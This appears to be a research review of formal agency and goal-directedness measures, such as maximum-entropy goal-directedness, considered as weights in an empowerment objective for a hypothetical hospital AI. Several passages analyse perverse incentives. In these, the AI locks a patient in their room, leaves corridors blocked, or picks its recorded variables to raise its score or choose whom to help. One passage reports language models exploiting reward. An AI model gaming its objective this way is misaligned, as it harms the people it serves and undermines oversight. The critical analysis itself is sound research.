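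That reply works only if the system is free to respond. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour is an inadequate guide because outside factors can stop a system from acting as it otherwise could. This is a particular problem for J. A prisoner who paces around a small cell moves much like the triangle that ran in circles, so the measure might favour "device" by millions to 1, which would leave the AI with almost no reason to unlock the cell.

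Another option is to look inside the system. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether an observer can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs updated by Bayes' theorem, and its outputs as the best actions given those beliefs and a goal. Part of this approach applies even to a machine with no outputs, so it might suit a paralysed person better than any record of behaviour. However, it requires knowing the machine's internal dynamics, which Biehl and Virgo call a strong assumption. It also requires exact Bayesian updating, which would exclude most people.

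### Many goals for one system

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) assume an observer who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. They look for combinations of beliefs and goals that would make the system's behaviour optimal. The beliefs are an imagined environment, which needn't resemble the real one, and the goal is an event in that environment that counts as success. The behaviour is optimal if no other behaviour would give a better chance of succeeding at least once.

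They find that every system has at least one such interpretation, and generally many. They also prove that a behaviour is the unique best response to some combination of beliefs and goal if and only if it is deterministic. A random behaviour can't be uniquely best, because it is a mixture of deterministic ones that would do equally well. Any deterministic behaviour is uniquely best in an imagined environment where the slightest departure from it makes success permanently impossible. For example, a falling stone could be interpreted as a perfect agent that believes it would fail forever if it left its parabola by a millimetre.

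McGregor and colleagues call this a "no-go theorem" of a sort, and name *Agents and Devices* as the kind of approach it challenges. If optimal behaviour has no special features, it is hard to see how watching behaviour could separate agents from everything else. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which contains the proofs, they question whether behaviour can distinguish them even in principle.

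Orseau and colleagues address this by penalizing longer descriptions. The stone's imaginary goal has to spell out the whole parabola, so describing the stone as an agent is no shorter than describing it mechanically. But telling stones from people then depends almost entirely on the penalty, which depends on the language in which the observer writes the descriptions. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet rank interpretations by how natural or useful they are. They suspect that the solution lies in the limits on what real systems can remember and compute.

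Such limits can also give an agent a reason to act randomly. In the absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver must take the second exit from a motorway but can't remember whether they have already passed the first. Always turning off and never turning off both fail, so the best plan is to turn off at random with some fixed probability. An observer who took random behaviour as a sign of a device would underestimate the probability that this driver is an agent.

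Having several possible goals does little harm to J by itself, because channel capacity has no variable for goals and G adds up the evidence for all of them. During part of the goal-switching walk, the evidence ruled out the magenta balloon but didn't show which of the other balloons the triangle was heading for, and the program still rated "agent" much more probable than "device".

Contrived goals cause the harm, so any score of this kind needs some way to exclude them. Vanessa Kosoy's score, which Xu and Rivera compare with this one, also penalizes complex goals. MacDermott and colleagues instead let the observer define goals over outcomes in the world but not the system's own actions, which rules out "do exactly what I do" as a goal.

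## Maximum-entropy goal-directedness as a weight

Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) comes closest among published scores to what graded weighting needs, because it doesn't move towards 0 or 1 as the record of an entity's choices gets longer. MacDermott and colleagues compute it by comparing how well a goal predicts those choices with how well a random guess does.

### From a goal to a prediction

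The observer first has to predict how an entity pursuing the goal would behave. The prediction must allow for mistakes, because otherwise a single one would rule the goal out. Orseau and colleagues used an error rate, under which a trivial slip is as likely as a disastrous one. MEG uses the principle of maximum entropy instead. For each achievable level of success, it takes the most random policy that reaches that level, so the observer assumes nothing about the entity except its goal and its competence.

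For a single decision, these policies have the form

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · U(d, s)) / Σ over d′ of exp(β · U(d′, s))

where U(d, s) is the average utility of choosing d in situation s, and β measures competence. If β is 0, every option is equally likely. As β grows, the best option becomes more likely, and costly mistakes become rarer than cheap ones. A negative β describes an entity that does worse than chance.

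MEG is the predictive advantage of whichever β fits best:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ over decisions D of ( log π_β(D) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

Here π is the entity's actual policy, E_π is an average over what it does under that policy, and |D| is the number of options in decision D. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts the choice, and the second measures how well a random guess predicts it.

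If getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, the best fit for the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time is β = ln 2, because e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, the maximum for a two-way choice.

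Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best β halves. This matters for a weight, since the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. Older methods for inferring goals lack this property. With β fixed at 1, the log probability for the perfect mouse rises from −0.13 to −0.018 when getting the cheese is worth +2 instead of +1 and missing it is worth −2 instead of −1.

### The algorithm

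When an entity makes a series of decisions, the value of an action depends on what it will do later. The algorithm therefore starts at the last decision and works backwards, giving each action the value

Q_t(d, s) = E[ U_t + (1/β) · log Σ over d′ of exp(β · Q_{t+1}(d′, s′)) ]

where s′ is the next state. Substituting Q for U in the earlier formula gives the predicted policy. The algorithm then compares the average utility of this policy with that of the real one. It raises β if the entity does better than predicted, lowers β if it does worse, and repeats until the two match. There is only one peak to find, so the search can't get stuck at a false one.

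The matching condition has a consequence that will matter several times below. When the goal is known, the score reduces to

MEG_U(π) = Σ log |D| − H

where H is the entropy of the most random policy that does as well as the entity. For the 80% mouse, this is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19. Nothing else about the entity's behaviour enters the formula. Two nurses who reach the right bed equally often get the same score for that goal, even if one always takes the same corridor and the other varies the route.

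### One success in a hundred

Suppose the mouse has 3 bits of empowerment. A designer could count all 3 bits if the mouse's MEG score is above 0.20 nats, which requires an accuracy of about 80.5%, or could multiply the 3 bits by MEG / ln 2.

| Moves towards the cheese | MEG (nats) | Contribution to J with the cutoff | Contribution to J with the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.020 | 0 | 0.09 |
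| 80% | 0.193 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 81% | 0.207 | 3 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.368 | 3 | 1.59 |
| 99% | 0.637 | 3 | 2.76 |
| 100% | 0.693 | 3 | 3 |

If the mouse succeeds one more time in a hundred, its 3 bits go from ignored to fully counted under the cutoff, whereas the weight adds about 0.06 bits.

The weight is still noisy. If a mouse's true accuracy is 80% and the AI watches it make 100 choices, the observed accuracy will usually be between 72% and 88%, so the mouse's contribution could be between 0.43 and 1.41 bits. But with the cutoff, the same mouse would get full weight slightly less than half the time and no weight otherwise.

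Short records also inflate scores. MacDermott and colleagues state that averaging over observed behaviour gives an unbiased estimate of MEG, which is true if the observer picks β beforehand. If the observer fits β to the same choices, a fair coin flipped once gets the full 0.69 nats, because either result fits some β perfectly. After ten flips, it still gets an average weight of about 0.08. A hospital AI would therefore tend to overrate the goal-directedness of anything it had observed only briefly.

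The weight also rises very unevenly with accuracy. Going from 99% to 100% adds 0.24 bits, four times as much as going from 80% to 81%, while a mouse that is right 60% of the time gets almost no weight. Capping the weight, as for the two hospital patients, would flatten the top of the curve. With w = MEG / 0.20, capped at 1, the weight at 80% would be 0.96.

### When nobody knows the goal

So far the observer has known what the mouse wants. This fits poorly with J, which uses empowerment to avoid guessing people's goals.

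MEG also has an unknown-goal version, which is the highest score the entity gets for any goal in a given class. If the observer suspects only that the mouse cares about cheese in some way, the class has three meaningfully different members: wanting cheese, wanting to avoid it, and not caring. For larger classes, MacDermott and colleagues represent the goal with a neural network and adjust it along with β. This search can stop at a local maximum, so in general it gives only a lower bound on the true score.

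An AI could compute the weight from the best-fitting goal and then discard the goal. Mistaking one goal for another would do little harm if both predicted the person's behaviour about equally well. The AI also wouldn't have to wait years to see how things turned out. A theorem in the paper implies that if someone's choices affect whether they buy a house only through their bank balance, they score at least as high for goals about the balance as for goals about the house.

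The two factors in J measure different things. Suppose four doors lead into four different corridors, and a person always takes the first because it goes to the ward. That person has 2 bits of empowerment because they could take any door, and 2 bits of MEG because their choice is predictable. Someone who picked a door at random would also have 2 bits of empowerment, but a MEG of 0. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* describes maximizing influence and pursuing a goal as opposites, because maximizing influence requires randomness, which pursuing a goal well tends to eliminate.

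### Why the thermostat scores 1

The highest possible MEG is Σ log |D|, which increases with both the number of decisions and the number of options in each. This makes sense if MEG measures evidence, because a larger problem gives an entity more chances to show that it isn't acting at random. Used as a weight, though, the raw score would heavily favor entities with more decisions or options. A patient deciding whether to have an operation makes one two-way choice and can score at most 0.69 nats. A robot vacuum cleaner making 100 four-way moves can score up to 139 nats, so even at 5% of its maximum it would have ten times the patient's maximum weight. Recording the same steering wheel's position as one of 16 angles instead of left or right would multiply the driver's maximum by four.

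One remedy is to divide each score by its maximum, which puts every entity between 0 and 1, but a thermostat can then contribute more to J than a person. A thermostat that always makes the single best choice between heating and not heating scores 1, while a person who makes the better of two choices 80% of the time scores 0.28. If the thermostat has 1 bit of empowerment and the person has 3, the thermostat contributes 1 to J and the person contributes 0.83. Under the causal test, a thermostat alone was not an agent, and its score on the Bayesian measure was about 0.5.

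Dividing by the maximum also lowers a person's score when the AI records choices unrelated to the goal. Suppose the AI records someone's morning as 20 two-way choices, only one of which affects whether they get to an appointment, and they always get that one right. Their score for that goal is 1/20, or 0.05. If the AI had recorded only the choice that mattered, the score would be 1. For an object with only one available action, such as a stone, both the score before division and the maximum are 0, so the ratio is undefined and the designer has to assign a weight by hand.

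### People who do the opposite

A policy that does as badly as possible on a goal scores as high as one that does as well as possible, if each is the only policy that does so. The mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets 0.69 nats. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a result is to be an accident, and that a mouse that consistently misses the cheese isn't doing so by accident. For readers who would rather call such a mouse negatively goal-directed, they suggest making the score negative whenever the entity does worse than random.

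Using the signed score as a weight in J would be dangerous. Suppose a patient with 3 bits of empowerment always refuses sedatives, and the AI scores the patient against the goal of being sedated. The patient's weight is −1 and their contribution is −3, so the AI could raise J by reducing their empowerment, for example by locking them in their room. Replacing negative weights with 0 would remove that incentive, but the AI would ignore the patient's empowerment even though their behaviour is entirely purposeful.

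The unsigned score suits J better because the weight needs to reflect whether a person is pursuing something, not whether the observer guessed the goal correctly. Someone who always went the wrong way by misreading directions would also keep a high weight, which seems right. When goals are unknown, the signed and unsigned scores give the same result as long as the class of goals includes the opposite of each goal in it.

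### Walking along a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of blowing the agent one square above where its move would take it. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

The first experiment used policies that act optimally except for a fraction ε of moves, which are random.

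| Random moves (ε) | MEG, known goal | MEG, unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores drop almost to zero well before behaviour is fully random, as a measure of purpose should. The large gap between the columns probably comes from the cliff. Random moves beside it lose a lot of reward, and the known-goal score depends only on the average reward. The unknown-goal search can also use where the agent goes, so it finds a goal that predicts the agent's path much better.

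The second experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four.

| Goal squares | MEG, known goal | MEG, unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The known-goal score falls by more than half between one square and three, although the agent behaves optimally throughout. MacDermott and colleagues explain that when more policies do well on a goal, doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. They don't explain the small rise at four squares. The unknown-goal search is also imperfect. In the top row, it found a score of only 34.3, but the true unknown-goal score must be at least 37.8 if the neural network can represent the real goal.

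### Easier goals, lower weights

In J, this property can give the AI a reason not to help. The person with the four doors always uses the first to get to the ward. If the AI connected the other corridors to the ward too, the doors would still lead into different corridors, so empowerment would stay at 2 bits. The weight here is the known-goal score divided by its maximum.

| Doors that lead to the ward | Known-goal MEG (bits) | Weight | Contribution to J |
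|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Opening a second corridor to the ward halves the person's contribution, and opening all of them removes it, even though the person hasn't changed. An AI maximizing J would leave the other corridors blocked unless opening them raised the person's empowerment enough to make up for the lower weight. With two corridors open, empowerment would have to rise from 2 bits to 4.

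The unknown-goal version mostly avoids this because its class can include the narrower goal of getting to the ward through the first corridor. That goal predicts the person's choice perfectly however many doors work, so the weight stays at 1. The same thing happened in CliffWorld, where the optimal policy consistently headed for the nearest ones even with four goal squares, and a goal limited to those nearest squares predicted it well.

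However, this works only for people with regular habits. If two doors work and the person picks between them at random, no goal predicts the choice with probability above one half, so the weight is 0.5. Regular behavior also isn't always a sign of purpose. A river that floods the same channel every spring would score the full 2 bits, because the goal of watering a particular field predicts it perfectly. If farmers moved their crops every year and the observer recorded which crop got the water instead of which field, the river's score would fall to 0, so the score depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses.

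### Trying and succeeding

The known-goal score depends only on how well an entity does, so it can't separate effort from ability. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) similarly criticizes confusing having a goal with being able to reach it, and points out that a mouse hunting for cheese in a maze without any is indistinguishable from one wandering at random.

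No direct extension of MEG seems to have appeared since 2024, but one of its authors has worked on this problem. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as how fully a system uses the abilities it has:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the system's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R_c is the result the system would achieve by using its abilities fully. A mouse whose poor sense of smell limits it to 80% accuracy has a GD of 1 if it reaches 80%.

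They estimated R_c by testing language models on each part of a task separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements with random errors of about 10% that it could repeat as often as it liked. Every model took fewer measurements per block when building something than when asked only to find a block's height, and most built worse towers than their measuring skills allowed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The ranking of the models stayed much the same across four tasks, which suggests that GD measures something stable. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

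GD would be fairer than MEG to a person with poor eyesight, but it would still give the perfect thermostat a 1. It also requires separate tests of each entity's abilities. An entity that made little effort in those tests would look incapable, and would then seem fully goal-directed when it made just as little effort in the main task. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks need less motivation than large ones. This seems reasonable for language models but would be hard to check for a cat.

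*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses a different scale, the intention quotient, which places an entity on a range from the worst to the best result that any available policy could achieve. It treats the size of that range separately, as a sign of how much evidence the situation can provide. The table compares the measures for a mouse that can reach the cheese every time.

| Moves towards the cheese | MEG / ln 2 | Signed MEG / ln 2 | GD | Intention quotient |
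|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 0.28 | −0.28 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0% | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

GD and the intention quotient rise linearly, without MEG's steep climb near perfection. But the intention quotient gives half weight to a mouse that moves at random, so using it as the weight would bring lamp switches back into J.

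Someone can also fail because of a mistaken belief. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through text mazes one step at a time. Its share of optimal moves fell as the mazes got larger and the walls denser, although its instructions stayed the same. They also trained small programs to read the model's internal activations, and recovered a rough map of where it and the goal were. Its moves were broadly consistent with that map, so some of its wrong turns may have been sensible given what it had represented. A confused patient who walks briskly to where the exit used to be is similarly acting on a mistaken belief, and a score based on reaching the exit would rate that patient close to chance.

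In another maze, which contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. Those moves are errors when measured against the goal in the model's instructions, but a class of goals that included collecting keys could explain some of them.

### Computing it for real entities

Measuring MEG requires a record of behaviour and a way to run other policies in the same environment, to find out how well an entity of a given competence would do. A hospital can't ask its patients to act out thousands of random policies, so the AI would need a simulation of the hospital. Computing empowerment already requires a model of what each person's actions would lead to, which reduces the extra work.

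Computation is a more serious obstacle. Each adjustment of β requires solving the whole task again, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that this may be intractable for large problems. They ran their experiments on a laptop, in a world of 40 squares with one agent. J would require a score for every entity that might count, and Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculation is intractable when entities respond to one another, as these do.

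MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical policies can have arbitrarily different MEG scores if they differ at the first step and so lead to different places, because MEG covers only the situations that an entity actually encounters. Suppose two patients have exactly the same habits, except that one turns left after getting out of bed and the other turns right. Either patient would walk straight to the canteen in the left corridor, which has clear signs, but would wander at random in the right corridor, which is unmarked. The first patient could have a weight near 1 and the second a weight near 0, even though w is smooth.

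## Whether an agency score describes the entity or the observer's model

If two observers watch the same patient and compute different agency scores, whom the AI helps depends on whose score it uses. More observation reduces disagreement caused by noise, but not disagreement caused by how each observer chose to model the patient. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that scores do depend on this choice. In their view, no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

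### Objections to scoring behaviour

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections to behavioural measures such as MEG are puzzles about unusual mazes. In one, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so a mouse that wants to reach the black hole behaves just like one that wanders at random. They think the verdict on the mouse's goal-directedness depends on how the observer models its choices, but MEG gives 0 under any model in which every choice is equally good. They accept that such puzzles are technical and easy to address.

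The objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. In a maze with one piece of cheese, these goals predict the same moves, so confusing them doesn't change the weight given to the mouse's empowerment. But if someone swaps the cheddar for mozzarella and the mouse loses interest, an observer whose list of possible goals contains only "cheese" will record a drop in goal-directedness, while an observer who listed "cheddar" won't.

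For a hospital, the most important objection is that when entities respond to each other, their agency scores depend on what the observer assumes about them. Suppose two mice want the same cheese, and the first sees the second walk away from it. The second mouse may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. To predict what the first mouse should do, the observer must assume whether the mice are cooperating or competing, and how far each reasons about the other's reasoning. Different assumptions give different predictions, and so different scores for the same moves.

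### Objections to looking inside

An observer could instead look for the goal in the system's internal states. Xu and Rivera tried this by fine-tuning copies of the language model Llama-2-7B, some with feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word) and others with feedback on one random token per text. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their internal activations. The classifier still worked on copies fine-tuned with a different set of maths problems. But this shows goal-directedness only if sparse feedback produces goal-directedness, which Xu and Rivera assume.

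Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems can implement the same goal in completely different ways, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. A goal can also lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse may find cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese.

They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to identify each network's task from its raw weights. That classifier did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence that networks don't encode goals, because goals are hard to detect in raw weights. Reordering a network's hidden units, for instance, changes the list of weights without changing what the network does.

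In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found something goal-like in activations. They gave the coding model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct lists of two to four small operations to program, such as checking for palindromes. They identified 122 attention heads (components that bring information from earlier text to the current position) whose combined output represented the next operation. They fed this output into a separate run of the model and asked it which operation was under way. When the output came from three tokens before the code for an operation began, the answer matched what the original run then wrote over 90% of the time. Inserting the same output while the model worked on a C++ program usually made it write that operation in C++.

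So a probe can sometimes find a goal that affects behaviour. But Sen Sharma and colleagues first had to choose what counts as a goal. They chose a state that the system commits to before acting, can carry out in several ways, and sustains while it acts. They also propose that the model keeps rereading its goal from the prompt, which would put part of the goal outside the network, as with the yellow cheese. And J requires comparing the model with a nurse or a dog, which a probe built for one language model can't do.

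### Four choices in a reference frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues more generally that whether something has agency depends on the observer's reference frame. It starts from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. An observer must make a choice before checking for each feature, and the four choices together form the reference frame.

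| Feature | What the observer chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | what belongs to the system | a stick may be part of the person using it or part of the surroundings |
| Source of action | which causal variables to include | a wall hit by a wrecking ball could count as "taking the action" of falling |
| Goal | what makes a goal meaningful | a rock behaves as if it wants to convince everyone that it is a rock |
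| Adaptation | which changes in behaviour count | a fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule itself never changes |

The authors call these choices arbitrary, and say that their argument is philosophical and has yet to be formally proved. The examples establish that some pairs of frames give different answers, but not how often two sensible frames would differ about a person, which is what matters when an agency score is used as a weight.

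Empowerment, the other factor in J, has the same problem. Abel and colleagues define it relative to an interface, which consists of two finite sets that someone has to specify, one of possible actions and one of possible observations.

### One nurse, three records

MEG depends heavily on which outcomes the observer considers as possible goals, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if its own actions can be the goal, so they say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would reveal little. The score can also be misleadingly low if the observer never records what the entity is aiming at.

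Suppose a nurse stands between two wards that are equally likely to ring for help, and the nurse always goes to the one that rang. The table shows the nurse's contribution to J under three ways of recording this situation, using MEG divided by its maximum as the weight.

| What the observer records as the outcome | Empowerment (bits) | Weight | Contribution to J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which ward the nurse reaches | 1 | 0 | 0 |
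| Which ward the nurse reaches and which one rang | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether the nurse is on a ward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The nurse does the same thing in all three rows. In the first, the nurse goes left half the time and right half the time, so no preference between the wards predicts the choice better than a coin flip. The second row adds the call, and the goal of going where the call came from then predicts every move. In the third, both corridors lead to the same recorded outcome, so even the nurse's empowerment disappears.

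The mistake in the first row is easy to make. MacDermott and colleagues warn about a version of it when they say that the observer of an instruction-following agent must include the instruction among the target variables. To avoid the opposite mistake, they exclude the entity's own actions from the possible goals, but this doesn't always work. Like the river that always floods the same channel, a lamp switch that has been off for ten years gets the full score, in its case for the goal of keeping the lamp dark. If the record included places and lamps but not calls, the switch would have a weight of 1 and the nurse a weight of 0.

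### Whether different measures agree

If several independent measures ranked entities alike, the choice among them would matter less. No one seems to have run both Xu and Rivera's behavioural measure and MEG on the same systems, but a small example shows how they can differ.

Xu and Rivera ask how much more likely a policy is to come from picking a random goal and pursuing it well than from picking a policy at random. Suppose a hospital lobby leads to a chapel with no other exit and to a hall, which leads to a garden and a café. A policy specifies where to go from the lobby and where to go from the hall if one gets there, so there are four policies, and picking one at random gives each a probability of 1/4. If the goal is instead set by giving the three destinations independent random values, the chapel is best a third of the time. The two policies that go to the chapel split that third,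 so each has probability 1/6, while each of the two that go to the hall has probability 1/3.

| Plan | MEG / maximum | Xu and Rivera's ratio | Ratio as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always to the chapel | 1 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Always through the hall to the garden | 1 | 1.33 | 0.57 |

MEG gives the two people the same score because it counts only the choices they actually face. The ratio is higher for the one who passes through the place with more exits. Using the ratio as the weight in J would therefore count options twice, once in the empowerment and again in the weight. This would disadvantage anyone who wants to stay where there are few options, such as in bed.

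Their experiments suggest the same thing. They trained their classifiers on 10,000 small random worlds, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful feature was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Policies that did so less often and could reach more states got higher ratings.

In a simulated taxi game, they expected policies improved by look-ahead search to rate as more goal-directed than ordinary trained ones. The classifier rated the two groups about equally, though it was less confident about the search-based policies. They then altered the trained policies so that each move that stayed put had a 50% chance of being replaced with a move to somewhere else. To their surprise, the altered policies rated higher than the originals. They call the taxi results inconclusive and note that no agreed ground truth exists for checking such a classifier.

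### Scoring language models

The best evidence of agreement comes from Everitt and colleagues, who measured how fully language models use the abilities they have. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025, running each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. In one task, the models had to build the tallest tower they could from two blocks. In another, they had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a harder version, they built the towers while 20% of their actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted them. A fourth task combined all of these.

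The ranking of the models was stable across the four tasks and mostly matched two other measures. One was how persistently a model rebuilt a 15-block tower that kept falling down, though the Gemini models were out of order. The other was how many measurements a model took when asked only for a block's height, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the exception. The ranking on this second measure is clear in the medians but much weaker in the means, because the weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement.

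This consistency is hard to explain if the scores reflect only the observer's choices. But one team designed all the tasks and set them in one world of blocks. Everitt and colleagues say hundreds of tasks across tens of domains would be ideal.

They also scored the models only on the goal in the prompt. A model that had learned to be brief in training might take few measurements because it was pursuing brevity, and so get a low score. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested five models in an experiment from cognitive science in which participants choose their own goals. People typically learned broadly and progressively, while some models exploited the reward and others did poorly throughout. A model's score for pursuing assigned goals may therefore be a poor guide to what it does when it has to choose its own.

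The choice of reference also matters in the maze experiments of Arghal and colleagues, who compared GPT-OSS-20B's moves with the best moves on the real maze and on the map they had decoded from its activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real maze were right on the decoded map. However, some moves that were right on the real maze were wrong on the map, so the overall share of optimal moves fell from about 87% on the maze to 82.5% on the map. An observer who scored the model against the map would count most of its mistakes as correct moves but still give it a lower score. It is also unclear whether the model uses that map to choose its moves, because editing its activations changed its moves only when the team edited every layer at once.

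### Fixing the frame in advance

A designer could accept all this but argue that a relative measure is still useful if everyone uses the same frame. A car's speed also depends on the frame, and police measure it relative to the road. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state the assumptions prominently and apply the methods only in suitable settings.

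*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes this approach to a test of agenthood whose requirements include some empowerment. It specifies what counts as outside the system, which objects the description contains, two time horizons, and a policy for keeping the system going. It compares systems only when these choices match.

Publishing a frame before the AI starts work would let two hospitals compute the same weight for the same nurse, and would let the nurse's colleagues notice that someone had forgotten to record the calls. But the comparison with speed is incomplete, because there is no rule for converting agency scores from one frame to another. Physicists have such a rule for speed, so observers on a train and on a platform can reconcile their figures, but no rescaling turns the nurse's 0 into a 1.

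A shared frame also doesn't measure every entity equally well. J has to compare nurses, dogs and delivery carts using one list of variables, and if that list omitted smells, a dog following a scent would look aimless.

### Who chooses the frame

The AI itself is the worst candidate for the observer, because if it can choose what to record, it can choose whom to help. Suppose it can give 1 more bit of empowerment to the nurse or half a bit to a delivery cart that always goes to the same ward. If the AI records only destinations, the nurse's weight is 0 and the cart's is 1, so it helps the cart. If it also records the calls, both weights are 1, so it helps the nurse.

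It could also raise J without helping anyone. If it recorded which of 1,024 floor tiles the nurse could reach, instead of which of two wards, the nurse's empowerment could rise from 1 bit to 10 bits without any change to the doors.

This could happen without any attempt to cheat. A capable AI would probably learn its model of the world from data, so no person would have listed the model's variables, and retraining could change them and everyone's weight along with them. To prevent this, the designers would have to compute J from variables that people had listed. They would then have to guess what patients, dogs and robots might care about, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

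An outside body, such as a regulator, could write the list, but it would have no neutral standard to copy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), which grades AI agents partly by the complexity of their goals, mentions four ways to measure that complexity: the length of the goal's description, its unpredictability, the computing resources needed to achieve it, and the number of interacting parts. These measures can give different results for the same goal. "Win at Go", for example, is short to describe but takes a great deal of computation to achieve.

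*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* suggests that researchers could select frames by how well they predict behaviour. This would favour recording the nurse's calls, but it would also favour the frame in which the lamp switch has the goal of darkness. To exclude that frame, the regulator could test each proposed frame on familiar cases and reject any in which nurses score near 0 or lamp switches near 1. This seems the most practical safeguard, although it relies on people already agreeing about the familiar cases. People don't agree about dogs or language models, so several frames could pass the test and still give them very different weights.

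## Counting every physical structure: Oesterheld's weighted utilitarian sum

Someone has to propose candidates, such as a mouse, a nurse or a lamp switch, before any of the scores so far can be used. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) needs no such list. Its formula counts every physical structure at every moment and relies on probabilities to give the meaningless ones negligible weight. The formula adds up satisfied preferences instead of empowerment, because it formalizes preference utilitarianism, which aims to maximize the total satisfaction of everyone's preferences. But it shows what happens when graded attribution completely replaces a membership rule.

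Earlier formal versions of utilitarianism, such as John Harsanyi's, also add up individuals' utilities, but they take the individuals and their utility functions as given. Oesterheld compares this to a game whose players are outside it. Real people and animals are made of the same matter as their surroundings, so a formula for the physical world has to specify which objects matter and what each one wants. Life, personhood and the ability to suffer are common criteria, but Oesterheld thinks they are very hard to define as yes-or-no properties of physical systems.

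### From a pattern of cells to a preference

Oesterheld replaces real physics with a cellular automaton. This is a set of cells, each in one of a few states, with a rule that determines the world's next state from its current one. The rule contains no concept of an agent. In the best-known example, the Game of Life, cells are on or off, and small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. A structure is any finite set of cells with their current states, so half a glider counts, as do two cells far apart. A history is the whole sequence of world states.

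If you found a very odd organism, you could try to learn what it wants by putting it in different environments and seeing what it brings about. But some results are poor evidence. Entropy increases almost everywhere, so an increase near the organism doesn't show that it wants entropy. A very complicated goal is also implausible from the start. Bayes' theorem allows for both points:

P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) · P(u) / P(str@i)

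Here u is a utility function, which gives every history a number, and str@i means that the structure exists at time step i. P(str@i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximize u would have put this structure there. P(u) is higher for simpler utility functions. In Oesterheld's version of the intentional stance, "this structure wants u" means that someone who wanted u chose it. Oesterheld doesn't think the structure has a true goal hidden inside it.

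The structure's welfare in history h is the average of the utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

U(str@i) = Σ over u of P(u | str@i) · u(h)

The total value of the history is the sum of U(str@i) over every structure at every time step.

For each structure, the probabilities of the possible utility functions add up to 1, so even a meaningless structure has to be assigned one. Oesterheld's solution is to give such a structure a high probability only for constant utility functions, which assign every history the same value and so provide no reason to prefer one history to another.

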